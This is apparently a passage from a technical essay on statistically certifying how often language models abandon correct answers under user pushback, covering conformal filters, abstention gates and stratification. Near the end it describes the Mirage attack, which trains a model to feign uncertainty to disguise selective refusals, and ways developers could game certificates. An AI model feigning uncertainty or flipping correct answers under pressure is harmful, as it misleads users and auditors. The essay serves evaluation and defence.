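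A good model can still fail this test. With a true flip rate of 0.5%, half the bound, a model would answer 299 questions without a flip only 22% of the time. Even with a rate of 0.1% in every stratum, it would answer all 2,295 without a flip only about 10% of the time. Issuers will usually have to allow for a few flips, which takes a larger sample. For a single stratum at 95% confidence, they need 473 questions if one answer flips and 628 if two do. They have to choose the number of questions beforehand, because an issuer that adds questions until the result looks good, or repeats the test with a new sample after each failure, will eventually certify a model that doesn't meet the bound.

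For rare facts, a bound of 1% may be impossible to achieve at any sample size. Suppose the tester of the invented model above draws 300 correct answers in each stratum and sees 6 flips (2%) among the well-known facts and 90 (30%) among the rare ones. The upper bounds that hold jointly with 95% confidence are about 4.3% and 35.6%. A user who wants a guarantee needs to combine these bounds instead of the observed rates. For a mix with 20% rare facts, the combined bound is 10.6%, compared with 7.6% from the observed rates. With 40% rare facts, it is 16.8%, compared with 13.2%.

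### Why paraphrases don't count as separate questions

A tester could reach 300 questions by writing ten wordings of each of 30 questions. But a model that has learned a fact well will probably keep its answer under most wordings, and one that has learned it badly may change its answer under several. At the extreme, all ten wordings of a question give the same result, so the test has only 30 independent observations. With no flips, the bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, instead of 1%.

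Results for different wordings of the same fact are usually similar but not identical. Survey statisticians approximate the effective sample size by dividing the actual sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per fact and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5%. De Marez and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models, which uses 87 distinct questions, has the same weakness.

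Paraphrases are still useful as challenges. The tester can draw a new fact each time and pick one of its wordings at random, which keeps the observations independent and includes the variation in wording. For a stricter certificate, the tester can try all ten wordings and count one flip if any of them changes the answer, so each fact still contributes one observation. A model's errors on facts about the same person can also be correlated, so it is safest to draw only one fact per entity.

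### Guarantees for groups of questions

The certificates so far describe a model as it is. Conformal prediction instead adds a filter and uses test data to decide how strict the filter must be to keep errors below a chosen rate. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, built on a version that removes doubtful claims from a model's response:

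1. Ask the model n questions, split each response into claims, and label every claim true or false.
2. Score the model's confidence in each claim, for example by how often it recurs in repeated samples.
3. For each response, find the lowest cut-off that removes all its false claims.
4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and choose the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
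5. In every new response, delete the claims that score below the chosen cut-off.

With 99 test questions and a permitted error rate of 10%, the filter uses the 90th lowest cut-off. The cut-off needed for a new question from the same population is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the filter's cut-off, in which case the filter removes every false claim. This holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, although the filter then deletes more true claims.

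This guarantee holds on average over all questions, so the filter can fail more often on obscure subjects if it fails less often on famous ones. The simplest fix is to sort the questions into groups and do the fourth step separately for each, so that the 90% guarantee holds in every group. Cherian and colleagues use a more general method that sets the cut-off by regression on features of the question. When those features are group labels, the method gives the same kind of guarantee for each group.

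They tested the method on GPT-3.5 Turbo's short biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by the page views each person's Wikipedia article received in January 2023. The confidence scores were poor predictors of whether a claim was true, so a biography passed if it had no more than three false claims after filtering. With one cut-off for everyone, the error rate varied with popularity. With the group guarantee, the error rate stayed close to the target in all five groups, because the filter kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones. This is the closest of these methods to a certificate by knowledge strength, although it concerns errors in biographies and no one challenged the model's claims.

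The method can't give a useful guarantee for a group that is too small. People with fewer than 100 views made up 1.5% of the set, or about 88 of the 5,890 biographies used to set the cut-offs. For a permitted error rate of 1%, calibrating separately on that group would require the 89th of 88 cut-offs, which doesn't exist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule for this case, which is to set the cut-off to infinity. The filter then deletes everything, so the guarantee holds but is useless. Avoiding this at a 1% error rate requires at least 99 biographies in the group.

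The 99 cases also give a weaker guarantee than the 299 questions in the earlier calculation. A conformal guarantee averages over the test data the issuer might have drawn, as well as over future questions. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) that the issuer's cut-off lets through errors more than 1% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% takes 299 cases. A certificate for one fixed system should use the stricter standard, since all its users will depend on the same cut-off.

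More recent filters delete fewer claims. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared methods for filtering biographies so that 80% would contain no false claims. With a single cut-off, 81% of biographies met that standard overall, but only 74% did for the least viewed subjects, compared with 85% for the most viewed. This method also deleted about 98% of all claims. Their own method combines scores from three language models and sets a cut-off for each group. It reached 81% for both the middle and the most viewed groups, and kept 51% of the claims about the most viewed subjects and 36% of those about the least viewed.

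Noh and colleagues also tested questions harder than the ones used to set the cut-offs. On medical questions with a target of 80%, the share of responses without false claims fell to between 65% and 77% in the three groups. Reweighting the test data to resemble the new questions raised the share from 68% to 76% in one group and from 65% to 84% in another, but in the third it fell from 77% to 75%. Group guarantees therefore don't protect against a change in the kind of question within a group, and reweighting requires some knowledge of what users are now asking.

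The same steps could limit flips if a system withheld answers when the model's confidence was below a cut-off. Each test question whose answer flipped would need a cut-off just above the model's confidence in that answer, and each question whose answer held would need none. The guarantee would limit the share of all questions that the system answers and then flips on. If that limit were 5% and the system withheld half its answers, up to 10% of the answers it gave could flip, so a certificate would have to state which rate it limits.

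### Why no test can cover every single question

Users would prefer a guarantee for the question they are about to ask. Cherian and colleagues cite an established result that, without strong assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a given error rate for every individual question and still give useful output. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) starts from the same limit and notes that a method can meet its target on average by exceeding it on easy prompts and missing it on hard ones.

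A sample can't rule out rare exceptions. If a model always flips on one question in a million, a test of 2,295 questions will almost certainly miss that question, and the results will look the same as for a model with no such weakness. A method that protected every question would have to allow for an exception anywhere, so it would have to withhold nearly every answer.

A tester can still certify a particular question by replaying it. If 299 independent replays produce no flips, the flip rate on that question is below 1% with 95% confidence. But that result doesn't apply to other questions, and testing every fact in an encyclopedia this way would take too many replays to be practical. Certifying groups of questions takes fewer replays, but a group's flip rate is less useful when its questions differ. If half the facts in a "rare" stratum never flip and the other half flip 60% of the time,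 the certificate will report 30%, although no fact in the stratum flips at that rate.

### Which variable should define the strata

A good stratifying variable would separate stable answers from unstable ones, be easy for outsiders to check, and keep its meaning when the developer releases a new version, but none of the candidates does all three.

| Variable | Evidence that it predicts flips | Who can check it | After a new model version |
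| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact frequency | Reversing the names in a fact lost more answers when the rarer name was less common | Anyone, if the training data is public | Changes only if the training data does |
| Popularity | Good evidence for accuracy, little for flips | Anyone | Same for every model, though attention shifts over time |
| Repeated recall | Poorly recalled answers change more when redrawn, but recall overlaps with confidence | Anyone who can query the model | Tester must measure it again |
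| Truth margin | Strong when a false claim comes before the question, weak in some models when it comes after the answer | Anyone with access to token probabilities | Tester must measure it again, and its scale may differ |
| Neighbour consistency | The low group lost about 1.5 to 2 times as much accuracy as the high group | Anyone who can query the model and verify about eight extra questions per fact | Tester must measure it again |

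Truth margin and neighbour consistency have the most direct evidence, but the archive in the earlier example could hardly use either. To recompute the flip rate for its own visitors, the archive has to sort their questions into the certificate's strata. It could easily look up page views for a few hundred questions, but measuring neighbour consistency for them would take tens of thousands of queries.

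Model versions are also hard to compare when the strata are defined by variables measured on the model itself. Suppose a model has 500 facts in its strong stratum, which flip 2% of the time on average, and 500 in its weak stratum, which flip 30% of the time on average. Of the weak facts, 200 flip only 20% of the time. An update changes only these 200 facts, halving their flip rate to 10% and improving the model's recall of them enough to move them into the strong stratum. The strong stratum's flip rate rises from 2% to 4.3% because the added facts flip more often than those already there. The weak stratum's rate rises from 30% to 36.7% because it has lost its most stable facts. Both published rates get worse even though no fact flips more often than before and the expected number of flips falls from 160 to 140.

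Grouping facts by popularity avoids this problem if the issuer uses page views from a fixed period, because each fact then stays in the same stratum. Popularity seems the best choice for the main published strata, though it probably predicts flips less well than the truth margin. An issuer could also break down one version's flip rates by margin or recall, which would help developers find unstable answers without affecting comparisons between versions.

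The issuer would still have to define popularity carefully. Braslavski and colleagues found that the correlation between English and Chinese page views was 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters, so a disaster could be classed as popular in one language and rare in the other. They also defined their tiers relative to each class. Car models average about 47,000 views a year and rivers about 1,500, and even a typical car in the tail has more than ten times as many views as the average river. A certificate that called both tails "rare" would therefore group entities with very different levels of public attention. Absolute cut-offs, such as fewer than 1,000 views a year, would be easier to interpret, though the lowest stratum might then contain almost no cars.

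### Fixing cut-offs before the test

An issuer that sees the flips before it chooses the cut-offs can move the boundary to leave a few bad results out of the best stratum. It can also try page views, links and recall in turn and publish whichever gives the lowest figure. Each attempt is another chance for an unsound bound to pass, and the stated 95% confidence doesn't account for these extra chances. The issuer should publish the variable, the cut-offs, the sample sizes and the list of challenges before testing begins. Ideally, it should draw the questions after the developer has fixed the model version, so that the developer can't train the model on them.

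The tester also needs separate data for sorting and testing when the model's own answers determine the strata. Suppose a model answers every fact in a set correctly 90% of the time. The tester draws ten samples per fact and puts the facts with ten correct answers into a "strong" stratum. About 35% of the facts will qualify by luck. If the tester used the same ten samples to measure how often answers change on their own, the stratum would appear stable. In new samples, 10% of its answers would be wrong, as in the rest of the set.

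Cherian and colleagues followed this rule in their medical experiment, using 1,421 questions to tune the confidence score and choose the error rates, and different questions to set the cut-offs and check the results. A certificate by knowledge strength could do the same with one set of data for choosing the variable and its cut-offs, a second for sorting the test facts into strata, and a third for counting flips. The second and third sets can use the same facts, but the replies must be new. If the variable is page views, the second set needs no model replies.

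## Certificates restricted to well-known facts

A developer whose model flips on 30% of its correct answers about rare facts can't certify those answers at a useful level, but could certify only its answers about well-known facts. If models flip less often on well-known facts, and a narrow claim that a tester can prove is more useful than a broad one that nobody can, an issuer should start with those facts and widen the scope as models improve.

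The first premise needs rewording, because a tester can also prove a bound for rare facts. In the earlier invented test that bound was 35.6%, which is valid but too high to rely on. The narrow claim is better because its bound can be low enough to use, and its usefulness then depends on how many questions it covers. Most people would find a 5% bound that covers half of all questions more useful than a 1% bound that covers one in fifty.

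The second premise has better evidence for confidence than for popularity. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made light and heavier edits to French-language questions and grouped six models' correct answers by the margin between the two most probable options. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest margins flipped most often. The most direct support for popularity is that reversing the names in a fact lost more answers when the rarer name was less common. None of those experiments had a user object to an answer. An issuer can measure the flip rate directly by testing well-known questions, so it doesn't have to assume that the premise is true.

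Even if both premises are true, publishing a restricted certificate doesn't prevent any flips. If the model keeps answering questions about rare facts as before, users will see just as many, and they won't know which answers the certificate covers.

### Sorting questions as they arrive

A restriction therefore needs a runtime gate, a program that sorts each incoming question before the user sees a reply. A popularity gate identifies the subject of the question and compares its page views with the certificate's cut-off. Mallen and colleagues similarly used popularity to decide which questions needed retrieved documents. A confidence gate uses the probability of the model's answer or checks how well several sampled replies agree. Depending on the result, the system answers normally, labels the answer or declines to answer.

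Popularity gates and confidence gates both make mistakes. A popularity gate has to match Edson Arantes do Nascimento to Pelé, and even then the model may answer less reliably under the less common name, as Nishida and colleagues found with other subjects. It may also admit a question about Marie Curie's doctoral supervisor because Curie herself is famous. A confidence gate has to measure confidence before anyone challenges the answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, models that flipped gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92, so a gate that measured confidence after the challenge would admit many of them. The wording of the first answer could be another signal, since Nikeghbal and colleagues found more flips after longer or more hedged answers.

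Suppose a model correctly answers 800 questions about well-known facts and 200 about rare facts. When users object, the model flips 2% of its answers about well-known facts and 30% of its answers about rare ones. The gate admits all 800 questions about well-known facts but also, by mistake, some about rare facts.

| Share of rare questions admitted | Admitted answers | Expected flips | Flip rate among admitted answers |
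| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 810 | 19 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 850 | 31 | 3.6% |
| 100% (no gate) | 1,000 | 76 | 7.6% |

When the gate admits 25% of the rare questions, they make up only 6% of the admitted answers but cause nearly half of the flips. When it admits 5% of them, mistakenly rejecting 80 of the well-known questions barely changes the flip rate (2.4%) but means the certificate covers 80 fewer answers.

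The tester therefore has to test the gate and the model together, on questions like those users ask. If the tester instead picks well-known questions by hand, the measured flip rate will be 2%, while users of the gate that admits 25% of the rare questions will see 3.6%. The flip rate still depends on the mix of questions, and the same gate would give 6.0% for the local history archive, where 40% of the correct answers concern rare facts.

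### The trade-off between risk and coverage

Machine-learning researchers call this approach selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, described its central problem as a trade-off between risk and coverage. A system that may decline uncertain cases can make fewer errors on the rest, but it handles fewer cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define the two quantities as follows:

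coverage = share of all cases that the gate accepts

selective risk = share of all cases that the gate accepts and the system gets wrong ÷ coverage

The gate that admits 5% of the rare questions covers 81% of the correct answers. Its selective risk, counting flips as errors, is 0.019 ÷ 0.81, or 2.3%. A certificate's coverage should be a share of all the questions users ask, including those the model first gets wrong. If the model correctly answers 90% of the well-known questions and 50% of the rare ones, users asked roughly 889 well-known questions and 400 rare ones, and the gate covers about 71% of the total.

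Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a method for choosing the cut-off. It sorts labelled examples by the classifier's confidence, tries a cut-off in the middle, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate among the examples that pass. If the bound is below the target, the method tries a looser cut-off, and otherwise a stricter one. With 5,000 examples this takes 13 rounds. Each round uses a thirteenth of the permitted chance that a bound is wrong, which keeps the chance that any of the 13 is wrong within the permitted total.

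They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their classifier mislabelled about 6.5% of the images when it had to label them all. With a target error rate of 1%, it accepted 79% of new images and mislabelled 0.9% of those, and the bound held with 99.9% confidence. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96%.

The method uses only the order of the confidence scores, so the scores don't have to match actual accuracy. But a good order does not by itself guarantee a particular error rate above a chosen cut-off. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this error rate is a separate statistical question.

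Some loss of coverage is unavoidable whenever a system's error rate is above the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum. Let μ be the error rate without a gate, α the target and p the share of questions the system answers. At most αp of all questions can then be both answered and wrong. Even if every declined question would also have been wrong, μ can't be more than αp + (1 − p), so

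share declined ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

In the invented example, lowering the flip rate from 7.6% to 3% requires declining at least 4.7% of the answers. That minimum is possible only if every declined answer would have flipped. A gate that uses only whether a fact is well known would have to decline 171 of the 200 answers about rare facts, or 17% of all answers. A gate with better signals of which answers will flip could decline fewer.

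### Abstention guarantees for language models

Language models can word the same answer in many ways, so a gate based on agreement first has to decide which replies agree. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had the model itself compare several of its replies to a question. The system returns the reply that agrees with the most others, or declines if that number is below a cut-off. To choose the cut-off, they use n questions with known answers and take the lowest one for which

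(number answered incorrectly + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 questions and a 5% limit, this allows four incorrect answers. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that answered only 10% of questions could therefore get half its answers wrong and still meet the 5% limit.

Later methods limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is closer to what users would expect. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes two of them. COIN calculates an upper confidence bound on that rate for each possible cut-off. LEC requires the expected number of wrong answers the system gives to be at most α times the expected number it gives in total, which allows less cautious cut-offs.

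Dong and Shinnou also use upper confidence bounds in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026). For each question, they sampled ten replies and measured how much the replies varied in meaning. They set the cut-off on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The table shows results for five of their seven models on TriviaQA, using the exact binomial bound.

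| Model | Error rate without a gate | Share answered, 5% target | Splits with no valid cut-off, 5% target | Share answered, 10% target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 72% | 0 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62% | 0 | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39% | 4 | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 24% | 34 | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 30% | 99 | 57% |

Qwen2.5-14B made fewer errors than Llama-3.1-8B but answered fewer questions at the 5% target, probably because its uncertainty scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-14B had to decline only 4% of the questions by Kotte's formula, but it declined 38%. The bound's allowance for chance explains part of that gap.

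The guarantee limits how often the method produces a bad cut-off over all attempts, and it counts an attempt with no valid cut-off as safe. Successful attempts can therefore exceed the target error rate. Vicuna-7B had a valid cut-off on only one split, and its error rate on the test half was 5.7%, above the target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Vicuna-13B had a valid cut-off on 14 splits, with an average error rate of 5.5%. A buyer who sees only the successful attempts doesn't get the same protection, so an issuer should also publish its failed attempts.

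The proof also doesn't fully cover the experiments. It divides the permitted chance of error among cut-offs fixed in advance, but the published procedure tests every observed score as a cut-off, allows each one the full chance of error, and keeps the loosest that passes. Dong and Shinnou acknowledge that the exact guarantee is clearest for a fixed list of cut-offs. Kotte's procedure avoids the problem by stopping at the first cut-off that fails.

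The rule for marking answers can matter more than the choice of bound. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its sentence similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.6. Kotte required an exact match and found an average error rate of 44% on TriviaQA for five models, including the three Qwen models in the table. At that error rate, any valid gate with a 5% error target would have to decline at least 41% of questions. Exact matching rejects some correct answers and loose matching accepts some wrong ones, so a certificate has to include its marking rule.

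These guarantees also assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Kotte moved gates from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate without a gate was above the target. In 14 of them, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target. A monitor that checked each answer against the correct one rightly certified none of the 16. However, few deployed systems could check every answer this way.

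All of these gates limit wrong answers rather than flips. But Dong and Shinnou's method works with any yes-or-no label, so a tester could challenge each correct calibration answer and label it a failure if it changed. The resulting bound would apply only to the kind of challenge used.

### Whether the covered questions are the useful ones

One objection to this restriction is that it limits certificates to the questions users least need help with. Anyone can check the capital of Australia in seconds, but someone researching a minor footballer may have no other source.

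But a model usually flips only when a user challenges its answer, and a user who objects to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia probably believes it is Sydney. That user needs a model that keeps its answer. Also, not everyone knows well-known facts, and some page views come from people looking up something they don't know.

These replies don't help the person researching the footballer, and some groups of users may ask more out-of-scope questions than others. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats declining unusual cases as a legitimate use of abstention, but also cites earlier research on its risks for underrepresented groups. A gate based on English page views could exclude subjects that are well known only to readers of other languages. Publishing coverage separately by language and topic would reveal such gaps.

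Declining to answer can also withhold more correct answers than it keeps from flipping. Suppose 10% of users object to an answer. Of the 200 correct answers about rare facts, 20 would then face an objection and 6 would flip. Declining all 200 would prevent those 6 flips but withhold 194 answers that would have stayed correct. If the model gets only half of the rare questions right, declining would also withhold 200 wrong first answers, which is a much better reason to decline than preventing 6 flips. When first answers are mostly right, it seems better to label them than to withhold them.

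A label also shows users whether their question is within the certificate's scope. However, users might take "certified" to mean that someone has checked the answer. If the model answers 90% of well-known questions correctly and abandons 2% of those correct answers when users object, 11.8% of its final answers will be wrong, unless the objections also lead it to correct some of its first errors. The label should therefore state the error rate of first answers as well as the flip rate. It should also stay the same when a user rewords the question, which a confidence gate doesn't guarantee.

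### Popular misconceptions and confident mistakes

Some well-known facts are also widely misreported. For example, many people believe that Vikings wore horned helmets in battle, although archaeologists have found no good evidence for it. A popularity gate would admit a question about this. If the model repeats the myth, the question is excluded from the flip rate because the first answer was wrong. If the model rejects the myth, a user who objects is defending a claim that probably appears often in the training data, so the model may change its answer more easily than the subject's popularity suggests. A tester can deal with both cases by reporting common misconceptions separately and counting wrong first answers as failures.

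A confidence gate might catch an uncertain answer about the helmets, but would miss a myth the model repeats confidently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement between samples with correctness in twelve combinations of models and tests. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1's samples agreed more than those of the other models tested, but its correlation was the lowest, at 0.20. A gate that accepts every answer with high agreement would therefore admit many wrong ones.

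Some questions on famous subjects have no correct answer, such as "Who opened the 1912 Olympics in Helsinki?" *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that confidence alone can't filter out such questions, because models are about as confident on them as on questions they get wrong. When a confidence gate also had to limit the number of unanswerable questions it accepted, it could be certified to accept only 12% to 31% of the questions the model answers correctly. For a model with 14 billion parameters, no confidence cut-off was good enough. The gate also needs a separate score for whether a question can be answered.

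Confident answers about real facts can also flip. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeating a wrong answer in the prompt without attributing it to anyone flipped 66.5% of correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked the model to double-check. At least half of the answers held with confidence above 0.99 flipped, so even a very strict confidence gate would hardly have helped.

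An issuer can reply that these flips wouldn't lead to a false certificate, because the test would reveal them and the model would fail. The issuer could then limit the certificate to milder challenges, which it would have to name. The certificate would then be accurate, but it wouldn't protect users who face stronger pressure, and narrowing the questions further wouldn't help them. The six models in that study had at most nine billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

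### Changing the scope without improving the model

Developers could try to widen a certificate's scope by making a model more confident without making it more reliable. For example, doubling all the model's logits would raise an answer's probability against a single alternative from 0.75 to 0.9. The answer would meet a cut-off of 0.9 but would be no more stable if pushes doubled too.

Raising a model's confidence scores without changing their order gets more questions accepted only if the certificate keeps the old cut-off. A method that sets a new cut-off for each version of the model would raise it and accept the same questions as before. Training a model to be confident about particular facts could change the order. New test questions would then reveal more flips above each cut-off, and coverage at the same target would fall. A popularity gate avoids the problem because page views don't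 depend on the model.

De Marez and colleagues warn that training a model to be less overconfident, though desirable, could shrink the margins that protect its answers from flips.

A developer might also lower a model's confidence to push awkward topics out of scope. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) describes an attack called Mirage, which trains a model to be artificially uncertain about cases its provider chooses. A lender, for example, could use it to turn away certain groups of applicants while appearing only cautious. As a defence, the paper proposes that an auditor use its own data to check whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that gives its answers on one topic a probability of 0.55 but gets 95% of them right would look suspicious. The provider supplies a cryptographic proof that it ran the model faithfully, so the auditor doesn't need to see the model's weights.

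The simplest way to manipulate a certificate is to choose a very small scope. A developer could admit only 1% of questions, all nearly impossible to get wrong, and publish a tiny flip rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to set a gate, and either could prevent this. A certification scheme could fix the highest acceptable risk and rank models by coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and rank them by risk. Either way, the scheme should measure coverage on questions that users ask, because a developer could raise coverage by adding easy questions to the test.

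A developer could also lower the flip rate by training a model never to change its answers, even wrong ones. Publishing the correction rate next to the flip rate would expose this.

### Four designs compared

The table applies four possible certificates to the invented model, using the gate that admits 5% of the rare questions. The percentages are expected flip rates and coverage. The published bounds would be somewhat higher than the flip rates to allow for chance.

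| Design | What it guarantees | What it hides | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pooled figure | A bound for the tested mix of questions, where 7.6% of correct answers flip | The 30% flip rate on rare facts | One set of test questions |
| Full stratification | Separate bounds for well-known facts (2%) and rare facts (30%) | Differences within each stratum | A set of test questions for each stratum |
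| Restriction alone | A bound for admitted questions (2.3%) | How many questions it leaves out, and how often those answers flip | A gate and one set of test questions |
| Restriction with coverage and other results | The same bound for admitted questions, published with coverage (71%) and an uncertified flip rate for the rest (30%) | Differences among admitted questions | A gate, a second, smaller set of test questions, and regular checks of coverage |

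The pooled figure takes the least work to produce, but it is useful only to someone whose questions resemble those in the test. Full stratification suits an organisation like the archive, which can sort a sample of its visitors' questions and calculate its own flip rate. It is less useful to a person asking a single question, who may not know whether the fact counts as rare.

Restricting a certificate to well-known facts gives that person a clear guarantee for questions within its scope, but the restriction alone makes models hard to compare. A model with a 1% flip rate on 10% of users' questions would look better than the invented model, which has a 2.3% flip rate on 71% of them. Publishing the share of questions each certificate covers corrects this, and publishing the uncertified results warns users about answers outside the scope.

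Those results don't have to be precise. If a tester challenges 50 correct answers about rare facts and 15 of them flip, the 95% confidence interval for the true flip rate is about 18% to 45%. That range is too wide for a useful guarantee, but it shows that these answers are much less stable than the certified ones. For a system that answers the public, the fourth design therefore seems the best choice, provided the issuer displays the uncertified figure as prominently as the certified one. An issuer that tests a larger sample of rare facts could publish a bound for them as well, which would combine the gate with full stratification.
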